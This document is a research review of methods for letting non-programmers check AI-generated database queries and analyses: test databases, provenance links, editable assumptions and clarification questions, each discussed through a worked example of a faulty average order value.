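A task counted as successful if the participant produced a working prediction pipeline in time and the researchers found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or trained and tested the model. MUSE users succeeded no more often than people with the DiLLS-style summaries, and the two-minute difference in time between the groups was not statistically significant. MUSE users did fix more warnings (p = 0.01), but these fixes did not necessarily correct errors. Some warnings concern risky methods, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, which may not have distorted the result.

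People with raw logs seem to have been more confident than people with DiLLS-style summaries, even though they succeeded in five tasks and the summary group in nine. This is assuming the paper lists the average confidence ratings in the order of the groups, as it appears to and as the table above does. With five people per group, one or two unusually confident participants could produce such a gap.

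MUSE users also gave higher ratings than the other groups for ease of verification and trust in the results (p < 0.001 for both). But the logs contain only five uses of the verification function across the ten MUSE tasks, so the checks participants ran cannot be the main reason for their higher trust. The study did not test the verification layer separately from MUSE's other features. Participants also did not accept or reject finished analyses, so the study did not measure how often they caught errors.

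### Test data that separate right queries from wrong ones

Real data may not contain the case that exposes an error, or the case may be hard to find among thousands of rows. A small test database avoids both problems if its rows make the right query and the wrong one return different results.

Miao and colleagues published a method for finding small test data in 2019. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the method starts with a database on which two queries disagree and finds the smallest set of rows on which they still do. It works only for some kinds of SQL, and it needs a second query to compare against. Tools that explain mistakes with counterexamples generally take this query from a trusted reference, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but ordinary users have no such reference.

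The smallest example is not always the clearest. A single order without items can distinguish the shop's two queries. The correct query returns the order's value, while the faulty query returns nothing because its join finds no match. But the manager might dismiss this example as unrealistic, since the shop has no orders without items. The example also does not show that the join repeats orders.

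Zhong and colleagues developed APEL, which compares candidate queries with one another rather than with a reference. A language model generates many candidates, and APEL searches for a small database on which the most likely ones return different results. A person then judges which result is right.

In the shop, the test data might consist of three orders:

| Order | Status | Value | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
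| 1 | shipped | 40 | desk, chair |
| 2 | shipped | 10 | lamp |
| 3 | cancelled | 130 | shelf |

Four candidate queries for the average order value would return four different answers:

| Candidate query | Values it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 40, 10, 130 | 60 |
| All orders, joined to items | 40, 40, 10, 130 | 55 |
| Shipped orders only | 40, 10 | 25 |
| Shipped orders only, joined to items | 40, 40, 10 | 30 |

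The manager sees the question, the three orders and the four results, but not the queries. If cancelled orders count, the answer is 180 divided by 3, or 60. If they don't, it is 50 divided by 2, or 25. Choosing either answer settles whether cancelled orders count and rules out the faulty join, although the manager may never learn that there was a join.

One test may not be enough. The patched query with `AVG(DISTINCT o.value)` would also return 60 here, because all three values differ. In a second test with single-item orders worth 10, 10 and 40, the patched query would return 25 instead of the correct average of 20.

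### How APEL chooses the data

APEL starts with a probability for each candidate, based on how often the language model produced it. It measures the uncertainty that remains by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each candidate, and the sum is over all candidates. Suppose the four candidates have probabilities of 30%, 50%, 10% and 10%, in the order of the table, so the faulty join is the most likely. The entropy is about 1.69 bits. If the manager never made mistakes, the three orders above would remove all of this uncertainty, because every candidate returns a different result. Without the cancelled order, the test would only separate the queries that join from those that don't, and would remove 0.97 bits. If every order were shipped and had one item, the test would remove no uncertainty.

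APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the rows at random, while trying to preserve this reduction, and produces a database of at most 30 rows.

People make mistakes, so APEL does not discard a candidate after one answer. It initially assumes that a person answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If the manager chooses 60 from five options (the four results and "none of the above"), the probability of the correct query rises from 30% to about 84%, and that of the query with the faulty join falls from 50% to 11%. If the manager then chose a result on a second question that only the correct query produces, its probability would rise to almost 99%.

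### The experiment with non-programmers

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. After a 12-minute video, the students answered questions about test databases for 240 requests from the Spider benchmark. The candidate queries came from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The databases averaged only eight rows, and about 2.5 students on average worked on each request.

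Codex's top-ranked query was correct for 59% of the requests. Once APEL had used the students' answers, its top-ranked query was correct for 75%, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy rose most for hard requests, from 43% to 73%, but only from 36% to 47% for the hardest group.

This is good evidence that people can improve the choice of query without reading SQL, but the 75% comes from combining several people's answers. Individual students picked the right option 72% of the time, so a manager working alone might do worse. The manager would have the advantage of knowing what their own question means. Some students spent a long time guessing at vague requests, such as one about a student named Kyle when the data contained two students with that name.

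The experiment measured how often APEL ended up with the right query, but not how often students rejected wrong or right queries. It also had no group that judged the same queries using a paraphrase or an ordinary preview. Some students found the work boring or difficult, for example when they had to add 170,115 and 50,456. A good test database therefore needs easy numbers as well as few rows.

Test data can expose mistakes that are difficult to see in either SQL or a paraphrase. One request asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query returned every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query wrongly returns "Alice". Two of the researchers used APEL to check the benchmark's 240 reference queries, which database experts had written, and corrected 61 of them. The errors included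 queries that returned only one person when several tied for youngest.

### Errors that all the candidates share

APEL looks for data on which the candidate queries disagree, so its tests may miss a mistake that all the candidates make. Suppose every candidate for the shop's average joins the items table, and they differ only in how they treat cancelled orders. APEL might then choose a test with one shipped order and one cancelled order, each with a single item. The manager would pick the correct result for those two orders, but APEL would select a query that still repeats orders with more than one item.

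If the test happened to include an order with several items, the manager could choose "none of the above". This would show that something is wrong, but APEL can only choose among its candidates. In the experiment, none of the candidates was right for 12% of the requests, which accounts for about half of APEL's failures. None was right for 31% of the hardest requests.

Shared errors can also go unnoticed in the experiment's answer key. The researchers looked for mistakes in a reference query when its output differed from the answer they had chosen in APEL. A mistake that never affected the output on the test data would have stayed in the key, so the true accuracy may be somewhat below 75%.

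An interface could instead ask the manager to work out the answer for a few small orders before showing any results. With the three orders above, the manager would get 60 or 25, and could then spot a faulty query that returned 55 or 30, even if every candidate was wrong. This takes more effort than choosing from a list, and it works only if the data contain a case that exposes the mistake. Comparing candidates can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the test data would always need to include common traps, such as orders with several items, tied values and empty cells.

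## Do links from a stated figure to its source cells help users find errors?

Managers often receive an AI-generated analysis as a written summary, without tables or code. Provenance links let them hover over or click a figure to see the data behind it. In an experiment with summaries of basketball statistics, people checked about 20% faster with these links but did not find more errors. In another experiment, highlights linking an answer to facts in the question lowered the share of errors people caught from 72% to 55%.

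### Three kinds of provenance

Database researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance. Where-provenance identifies the cells from which a query copied a value. Why-provenance identifies the rows that contributed to a result, and how-provenance records the operations that combined them.

The shop's faulty average of 90 has no where-provenance of its own, because the query calculated it rather than copying it from a table. But the query copied the five values it averaged, three of them from the cell containing 120. A link from 90 to its source cells would therefore highlight 120, 60 and 30 in the orders table.

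| | Faulty average, 90 | Correct average, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Source cells | 120, 60 and 30 | 120, 60 and 30 |
| Contributing rows | three orders and five items | three orders |
| Operations | (3 × 120 + 60 + 30) ÷ 5 | (120 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3 |

Both averages have the same source cells, so these cells, like SQLucid's highlights, help only a manager who redoes the calculation. The contributing rows hint at the mistake, because items have no obvious place in an average of order values. The operations show the mistake, which is that the query counts order 1 three times and divides by five.

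Researchers write how-provenance as a formula in which multiplication means that the query joined two rows and addition means that it collected several rows. With o for orders and i for items, the shop's joined table is

o₁i₁ + o₁i₂ + o₁i₃ + o₂i₄ + o₃i₅

Setting a symbol to 0 shows what the result would be without that row. Without the lamp (i₃), four joined rows remain and the average falls from 90 to 82.5, although no value in the orders table has changed. An average of order values should not depend on how many items the shop has listed.

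### Placeholders that software fills in

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that creates the links while the model is writing. The model receives the data as a list of named fields. Where it would normally state a value, it writes the field's name as a placeholder. Ordinary software then replaces each placeholder with the value and keeps the link to the field.

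Suppose the model wants to tell the manager: "The average order value is 90, so most orders qualify for free delivery, which starts at 65." If its data include the query's result and the shop's delivery terms, it would write something like this:

> The average order value is `result.average`, so most orders qualify for free delivery, which starts at `delivery.minimum`.

The software fills in 90 and 65. When the manager hovers over 90, the display highlights a result cell that contains 90. This shows that the model copied the number correctly, but not how the query calculated it. The words "so most orders qualify" have no link.

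A placeholder can also contain a calculation. In one of the paper's examples, a placeholder adds a basketball team's points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score. If the model had the orders table, it could write a placeholder that adds the three order values and divides by three. The software would return 70, and the manager could inspect the calculation.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from before 2025, rarely linked a figure to the wrong field when Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested them. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries and judged more than 99% correct for both models. A simpler method, searching the data for any field with the same value, was right less than half the time. Basketball data contain hundreds of small numbers, so a 7 in the text might match many players' rebounds or assists.

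Placeholders can make the text worse, however. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer to 94% when it wrote normally and to 66% when it wrote with placeholders. GPT-4's score fell only from 94% to 88%. When GPT-3.5 had to compare several companies, it sometimes referred to all the right numbers and then named the wrong one as the largest. The researchers suggest that the field names made the values harder to compare. A reader who checked every link in such an answer would find nothing wrong with the numbers.

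### Finding the cells afterwards

Other systems look for the supporting cells after the answer has been produced. *TraceBack* (2026) defines the task as finding the smallest set of cells in a single table that is enough to derive the answer. The set includes cells that the answer doesn't mention but that are needed to derive it. For a question about the efficiency of wind power, for example, the set includes the cost and scalability cells as well as the efficiency cell.

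*ViTaB-A* (2026) evaluates multimodal models, which can read images as well as text, on a similar task. Each model receives a table, a question and an answer, with a prompt to return the coordinates of the cells that "contain or support the given answer".

That instruction is risky when the answer is wrong, because the model may still find cells that seem to support it. The values of orders 1 and 2, 120 and 60, happen to average 90, so a model given only the orders table and the answer could link 90 to those two cells. That link would be false, because the query used all three orders. The manager might conclude that the query had left out order 3 and never learn about the join. Like a paraphrase, a link explains a figure faithfully only if it comes from the computation itself.

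### Claims tied to program variables

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the links while an AI agent analyses data in Python. After every step, it compares the program's variables, which are named intermediate results, with those from before the step. It also examines the code to see which older variables each new one depends on.

The agent adds sentences to this record with two commands. `bind` attaches a claim to an existing variable. `infer` adds a conclusion, together with the earlier claims it rests on and a reason. For the sentence about free delivery, the record might grow as follows:

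1. The code joins the orders to the items and stores the average in the variable `avg_value`. VeriGraph records that `avg_value` depends on the joined table, which in turn depends on the orders and items.
2. The agent uses `bind` to attach the claim "The average order value is 90" to `avg_value`.
3. It uses `bind` again to attach "Free delivery starts at 65" to a variable that it read from the shop's delivery terms.
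4. It uses `infer` to add "Most orders qualify for free delivery". It lists the two earlier claims as premises and gives the reason "90 is more than 65".

When the agent submits its answer, VeriGraph keeps only the parts of the record that support the final claims. The manager can trace the conclusion backwards and may notice two problems: the average of order values depends on the items table, and the reason for the conclusion compares an average with a minimum, which doesn't show anything about most orders. Even if the agent corrected the average to 70, the conclusion would still be wrong, because only one of the three orders is worth at least 65.

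VeriGraph doesn't detect either problem by itself. `bind` requires the variable to exist but doesn't restrict how the agent describes it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". In the example, the agent has attached a claim about orders to an average over items. `infer` requires the premises to exist but doesn't check whether they justify the conclusion. During training, a separate model gave each inference a score of 1 if the conclusion followed from its premises and −0.5 if it didn't. This should make unsupported conclusions rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

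Jin and colleagues measured the links by their grounding rate, the share of an answer's claims that a language model judge could recover from the recorded evidence. VeriGraph, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, scored 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary data agent that used GPT-5.4.

Well-linked answers can still be wrong. When Jin and colleagues left out the training on complete analyses, the grounding rate rose to 95.0%, but the score on TableBench, a set of questions about tables, fell from 73.6% to 6.2%. The grounding rate also doesn't measure whether people who follow the links notice errors.

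### What a correct link cannot show

A link can lead to the right cells even when the sentence containing it is wrong. All the sentences below are false or unsupported. In the second example, a clerk has typed the status of order 3 as "Shipped", with a capital letter.

| Sentence | Cells behind the figure | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "The average order value is 90." | the values of all three orders | The join counts order 1 three times. |
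| "The average shipped order is worth 120." | the value of order 1 | The filter looks for "shipped" and misses order 3. |
| "Customers cancelled 20% of orders." | the status of order 2 | The query divides by five item rows instead of three orders. |
| "The chair cost 120." | the value of order 1 | The 120 also covers the desk and the lamp. |
| "The average order value is 70, so most orders are worth at least 65." | the values of all three orders | Only one order is worth at least 65. |

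The missing order is especially hard to find because the query didn't use it, and links lead only to what the query used. *TraceBack* aims to find the smallest set of cells sufficient to derive a figure, which makes the order even harder to find. Order 1 is sufficient to derive 120, so the display would not need to include order 3.

A link to the computation would expose some of these mistakes. If the display showed that the query divided by five rows from three different orders, the manager could see both the repeated order and the wrong denominator. To reveal the missing order, the link would need to show the filter and list the statuses it excluded, including "Shipped". If the link led only to the Python code, the manager would also need a plain-language explanation of the code.

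The computation doesn't help the manager find the error about the chair's price, because the error is in the words around a correct number. It also can't justify the claim about most orders. VeriGraph would show the premises behind that claim, but the manager would still have to recognise that an average doesn't describe most orders.

A link can also leave an error hidden if it stops at a joined table. Fekete, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era*, point out that most visualization systems assume a single input table, and warn that hiding the joins behind it can cause subtle errors. If the shop's link ended at the joined table, the manager would see the values 120, 120, 120, 60 and 30, which do average 90. The manager would need a link to the original orders to see that the repetition is wrong.

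### Faster checks, but no more errors found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen's links with 60 people. Each participant read four summaries of basketball games, two with links and two without, and decided whether each agreed with the table of statistics next to it. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error.

The planted errors were the kind that links should reveal. In a practice example, the text credited the player Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The instructions explained this, so participants knew how to use the links to find a wrong reference.

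| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in own verdict, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of reaching a verdict, from 1 to 5 | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The links reduced the time and effort needed to assess an output, which Fekete and colleagues call verification cost, but participants found errors equally often with and without them. Perhaps people can also find this kind of error by looking up each number in the table, only more slowly. The experiment could also easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, because participants judged only about 60 wrong summaries in each condition.

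The saving of about half a minute is useful if people have many summaries to check. But it is an average across correct and incorrect summaries, so it doesn't show whether people confirmed correct text sooner or spotted errors sooner. The experiment also tested only whether the text agreed with a trusted table. If the shop's query had produced that table, a summary that gave the average as 90 would have counted as correct.

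### Do links make people check less?

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found in *HoT* that links can make errors harder to catch. They asked models to highlight the key facts in a question and to use matching highlights where the answer relied on them. The questions involved arithmetic or reading comprehension, and the models predated 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to see answers with or without the highlights. The answers were otherwise the same, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student judged ten answers and had at most two minutes for each. The table below shows the catch and false rejection rates calculated from the reported accuracy, along with the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c.

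| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| False rejection rate | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.11 |

With highlights, students were faster and more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 17-point fall in the share of wrong answers they caught is about 2.6 standard errors, if the two groups were about the same size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on correct answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

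Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. At the measured rates, this is true if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. If 90 out of 100 were correct, people with highlights would accept about five more correct answers and miss about two more wrong ones. In that case, highlights would do more harm than good if a missed error were more than three times as harmful as a false rejection.

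The shorter times and missed errors could mean that students checked less carefully because the answers looked well supported. But students may have checked just as carefully and found the highlighted answers more convincing. The times alone can't show which happened.

Sources had a better effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment in which people answered questions with a model's help. Sources tended to make them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. When the model was wrong, people were most accurate if its response included sources but no explanation. But some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made a response more credible, and 29 said they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no sources.

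The difference may depend on what people find when they follow a link. A source can contain the right answer and so contradict the model. The highlights in the study by Nguyen and colleagues led only to facts in the question, which were correct even when the model had reasoned badly from them. SymGen's links can reveal some errors but not others. They contradicted the text when the model had used the wrong field, as in the planted basketball errors, though people found those errors as often without links. They would not contradict the shop's average, because the linked order values are all genuine.

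This also makes it risky to check only the unlinked text. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from MIT EECS, the department where most of SymGen's developers work, presents the unhighlighted parts of a response as the ones that need additional checking. In the sentence about free delivery, this advice would rightly lead the manager to question "most orders qualify", which has no link, but it would also lead the manager away from checking the 90.

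## Does it help to show the AI's assumptions and let users edit them?

The shop's average order value could be 70 or 75, depending on whether cancelled orders count, even if the query has no faulty join and every link leads to the right cells. Comparing the code with the question can't show which figure the manager wanted, because "the average order value" fits both calculations. The manager could say in a moment, but only if they knew that the query relied on an assumption about cancelled orders.

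People often leave such choices open when they ask other people for data. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a dataset of 2,459 conversations in which users asked SQL experts for queries. In 32% of them, the expert needed to clarify what the user meant, whereas a language model can pick an interpretation and answer without asking.

### How often models leave a choice unmentioned

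Xu and colleagues measured this with sets of three requests that differ in only one choice. Two of the requests each specify a reading, and the third leaves the choice open. A set for the shop might look like this:

| Request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| "the average value of all orders, including cancelled ones" | 70 |
| "the average value of all orders except cancelled ones" | 75 |
| "the average order value" | 70 and 75, with a note about the choice |

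The first two requests test whether a model can compute each reading. If it can but returns only one reading for the third, the problem is that it didn't report the choice.

The real sets use longer queries on 12 benchmark databases. Two of the researchers reviewed the sets without seeing any model's answers and kept only those where a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. The results cover 204 sets. The researchers prompted the models to state any important assumption the request left open and to add SQL for other readings, so people who type only a question may see the models report fewer choices.

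| Model | Returned both readings when it could compute both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models mentioned that there was a choice between readings in 38% to 70% of all sets. When asked directly for the reading they had left out, they computed it correctly in 72% to 94% of cases. Some responses mentioned the choice but gave only one answer, as GPT-6 Luna's did in 65% of the sets where it mentioned the choice and could compute both readings.

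The models were worst at reporting choices that depend on a small detail of the SQL. Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings in 68% of the sets about how to average grouped data, but in only one of 22 sets about whether to return every tied row. When the request had already settled the choice, each model treated it as open in at most one of 204 responses, so needless warnings were rare.

An unstated interpretation can change the answer a lot. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in a region have made a transaction with a certain bank. The benchmark's reference query counts the rows after a join and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Most people would probably call 2,260 a mistake, like the shop's 90, so a list of assumptions could expose errors as well as matters of preference.

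The 204 sets mainly cover averages, cut-offs, ties, counting units and missing values. They don't test whether to count records such as cancelled orders, so models may report that kind of choice at a different rate.

### Three interfaces for the same analysis

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents three interfaces that display a model's assumptions in different ways. All three used GPT-4 Turbo to write Python. Before building them, the researchers watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption the model had made.

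The baseline conversational interface works like an ordinary chat tool. It lists the model's assumptions and planned actions, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. Users can't edit the list or the code, so they have to request changes in a new prompt.

The stepwise interface divides the task into smaller goals. For each goal, it lists assumptions, each paired with an action, and users can edit, add, delete or reorder them. It then writes and runs the code for that goal before proposing the next.

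The phasewise interface has three stages, each covering the whole task. The first shows the columns the model identifies as relevant, with editable assumptions about each column and the final output. The second shows an editable plan in plain language, and the third shows the code.

Both new interfaces also let users edit the code, ask questions about it and run "side queries" to explore the data without interrupting the main analysis.

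### What one edit changes

In the stepwise interface, the shop's analysis might include the assumption "Every order counts" with the action "Use all rows". The code would then be:

```python
counted = orders
counted["value"].mean()    # 70
```

The manager changes the pair to "Cancelled orders do not count" and "Remove rows with the status cancelled". The system writes new code:

```python
counted = orders[orders["status"] != "cancelled"]
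counted["value"].mean()    # 75
```

In the phasewise interface, the manager would edit the assumption listed under the status column. The system would add a step to the plan to remove cancelled orders, then rewrite the code.

These edits affect only what comes later in the analysis. Suppose the model's code had contained the faulty join and an analyst had deleted it by hand. If the manager then changed the assumption about cancelled orders, the system would replace the corrected code. The new code might include the join again, in which case the result would be 97.5 instead of 75. The system keeps the earlier version in a separate tab but does not carry the correction over to the new one. Some participants avoided editing early assumptions for this reason.

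Kazemitabaar and colleagues also found that the model sometimes failed to apply an edited assumption. The list would then show cancelled orders as excluded while the code still included them. Users therefore need to check that the result changes as they expect, in this example from 70 to 75.

Xu and colleagues compared ways of passing a user's choice to a model. It worked best to keep the original request word for word and add the choice as one clause, such as "Do not count cancelled orders". This way, the four models computed 80.7% of the readings correctly. Accuracy was 10.5 points lower when a model combined the request and the choice into a new question. These rewritten requests usually kept the choice but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column. Even with the best method, about one query in five was wrong, so users who pick the right assumption still have to check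 the query.

### More control, but no measurable gain in finding errors

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested their three interfaces with 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. Each person did two tasks on each interface, with 15 minutes per task. The researchers made the datasets messy enough that the model failed every task in ten trial runs on each interface. For example, when asked to find the top-rated Nivea products, the model left out some of the brand's sub-brands and didn't clean the ratings properly.

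Participants knew they were responsible for finding the model's mistakes. When they said a task was done, a researcher checked the answer and gave a hint if a problem remained.

| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Approximate average time | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

Neither the number of hints (p = 0.61) nor the time differed significantly, and there were too few incomplete tasks to compare.

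Participants felt more in control with the stepwise (p = 0.001) and phasewise (p = 0.004) interfaces than with the baseline, and found it easier to step in and correct the model. They also found verification easier with both interfaces, though these differences only just met the study's threshold for significance. They did not rate the tasks as easier or feel more successful.

The number of hints is the closest measure of missed errors, because participants needed a hint when they had declared a wrong answer finished. If each hint concerned a different task, participants missed errors this way in 36% of tasks with the baseline and 22% with the stepwise interface. This 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points because there were so few tasks, so the stepwise interface may have helped considerably or not at all. Every task also began with a wrong analysis, so the experiment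 didn't test whether people would have rejected correct ones.

The baseline also showed assumptions, so the experiment doesn't test whether showing them helps. It compares a fixed list with a package that included editable lists, smaller steps, editable code and side queries. Much of the sense of control may have come from editing code, since many participants were frustrated that they couldn't do this in the baseline. Editing may encourage scrutiny, as one participant said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

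The shop's manager might also benefit less than these participants, who relied on reading the code and inspecting intermediate variables to verify an analysis, whichever interface they used.

### Asking before answering

A system can also ask the user about a choice before it gives an answer. DialSQL (2018) looks for likely mistakes in a generated query and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them. MISP asks while it is building the query, at points where the model's confidence is low, so it misses choices that the model makes confidently. For example, if the model confidently includes cancelled orders, MISP won't ask about them. MISP's users completed far fewer tasks than people who were given editable steps.

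Some newer systems generate many candidate queries and ask users about the differences between them. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes one that picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty, the same principle APEL uses to choose its test data. The paper reports better accuracy on benchmarks but notes that real users may give wrong or ambiguous answers.

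PleaSQLarify, by Chan and colleagues, uses GPT-4o, a model from before 2025, to generate about 50 candidate queries and groups them by their results. It then asks yes-or-no questions about pieces of SQL. For the shop, it might show the condition `status <> 'cancelled'`. If the user clicks "Yes", the system keeps only the candidates with that condition and asks about another difference between them. Users can also explore a map of the candidates and see what each one returns.

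Twelve people who knew some SQL tried the system on up to five ambiguous requests about films. Four said they hadn't realised a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One noticed only then that films "lasting 2 hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. Five participants found a query they considered more useful than the one they originally wanted.

However, seven of the 12 failed at least once to find the reading they had started with. They settled on another they found satisfactory, perhaps because they had changed their minds or accepted what was available. The study had no comparison interface, so it doesn't show whether people reach the right query more often this way than with an ordinary chat tool.

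Like APEL, these systems miss a choice when every candidate makes it the same way. When Xu and colleagues had models write five queries for each of 55 open requests, without asking for explanations, the five included both readings for at most 14 requests. Fifty candidates would probably cover more readings, but could still miss one that the model rarely produces.

### Questions or a list?

Asking the user to clarify first delays the answer, even if the model's first guess would have been right. Xu and colleagues instead propose listing the possible readings of the question, answering up to four of them in separate calls, and showing the answers together. The shop's manager would see 70, with a note that leaving out cancelled orders gives 75, and would not need to reply if they wanted 70.

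In simulated conversations with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, this method needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, but real users may not. The turn count also leaves out the time users spend reading extra results.

Showing every answer becomes impractical when a request leaves several choices open. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for total revenue for each nation in 1995. The revenue could be before or after discounts, with or without returned items, and by the customer's nation or the supplier's. Any of four dates could decide which sales belong to 1995. Together these choices allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings.

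Hu and colleagues present the choices separately, so the user makes four selections instead of comparing 32 answers. Their panel has multiple-choice questions for fixed alternatives and sliders for vague terms such as "high". Users can dismiss questions they consider unnecessary. After each selection, they see the new query and result.

The researchers compared this panel with other methods using o4-mini, a model from 2025, and a simulated user:

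| Method | Correct final queries | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with unlimited questions | 43.7% | 34 |
| Conversation with at most one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| List of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Panel of separate choices | 42.4% | 18 |

The panel was about as accurate as an unlimited conversation and took roughly half the effort. The effort score counts the tokens (words or parts of words) that the simulated user writes, plus a tenth of those it reads. This low weight on reading favours methods that give users a lot to read and little to write. In a user study, people also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the panel, but these ratings don't show whether they chose the right interpretations.

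Participants in the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues often wanted to see a result before they reviewed any assumptions. For the shop's manager, an immediate answer with a short list of choices below it would probably work better than a form to fill in first.

### What a list of assumptions can miss

A model can list only the assumptions it recognises. Hu and colleagues tested how well models recognise them, using 101 ambiguous questions about large, realistic databases. They turned these questions into 311 tasks by varying what the user meant. The models had to list every ambiguity in a question and its possible interpretations.

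| Model | Listed every choice and reading | Listed exactly the right ones | Correct query when given the right choices | Correct query when it had to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 9% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31% | 11% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61% | 0% | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a complete list most often, but its complete lists always included unnecessary entries. The models often listed choices that the database had already settled, or repeated the same reading in different words. Users would have to read through these extra entries to find the choices that matter.

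People also overlook assumptions. When the researchers reviewed their own annotations, they found errors in over 60% of the questions, including missing choices and readings. They had spent about two and a half hours in total on each question, so a manager who glances at a list is unlikely to notice what it lacks.

Long lists can be tiring as well. Participants felt more overwhelmed by the phasewise interface than by the conversational one (p = 0.008), and one complained that some of its assumptions were irrelevant to the task. An interface could shorten the list by running the query under each interpretation and hiding choices that don't affect the result. In the BIRD benchmark, Xu and colleagues tried another interpretation on 664 questions that left a choice open, and the answer changed for only 156 of them (23%). But a hidden choice can become important when the data change. If the shop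 had no cancelled orders this month, the manager wouldn't need to decide whether they count, but for a monthly report, the interface would have to check again after the next cancellation.

A stated assumption may also fail to match the code. This was rare in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where another model judged that the stated reading matched the SQL in 99% to 100% of responses. But the model being tested wrote the statement and the query together, and a mismatch is probably more likely when a user edits the list and the system has to generate new code. A stated assumption can also be as vague as a paraphrase, and fit both the correct query and the one with the faulty join.

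Finally, users may not know which assumption is right. A data analyst may not know the shop's policy on cancelled orders, and the manager may not know whether an average should skip missing values. Side queries can help users check facts about the data, and participants used 62 of their 82 side queries to understand the data and its limitations. But a side query can show only that one of the three orders was cancelled, not whether the shop should count it.

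A company can settle recurring questions like this in advance by storing an agreed definition of "average order value" that every query must use. The manager would then have to review only the choices the definition leaves open, such as what to do when two products tie for first place.

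## When do explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy?

Editable assumptions made people feel more in control of an analysis, but did not measurably help them find mistakes. Research on AI advice suggests that explanations are most likely to raise confidence without improving accuracy when they give people reasons to believe an answer but nothing they can easily check. Most of that research used puzzles and exam questions, but one experiment tested people querying databases.

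### Faster queries without better answers

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared an AI query tool with writing SQL by hand. Ten people used a commercial product, given the pseudonym SQL-LLM, that writes SQL with GPT-4o, a pre-2025 model. Ten others wrote their own SQL in the editor of Snowflake, a data platform. All 20 knew SQL and answered the same 12 benchmark questions, with hints that named the columns to use.

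| | SQL-LLM | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per query | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

SQL-LLM cut the time per query by 31% in the main statistical model (p = 0.03). It did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it. Accuracy was 18 points lower with SQL-LLM, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant for whom SQL-LLM timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks. The first version of the paper reported higher accuracy with SQL-LLM. Ipeirotis and Zheng could not trace those figures to graded answers, so they ran and graded every submitted query again.

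One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people like Douglas Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21, an error that isn't apparent from the number alone.

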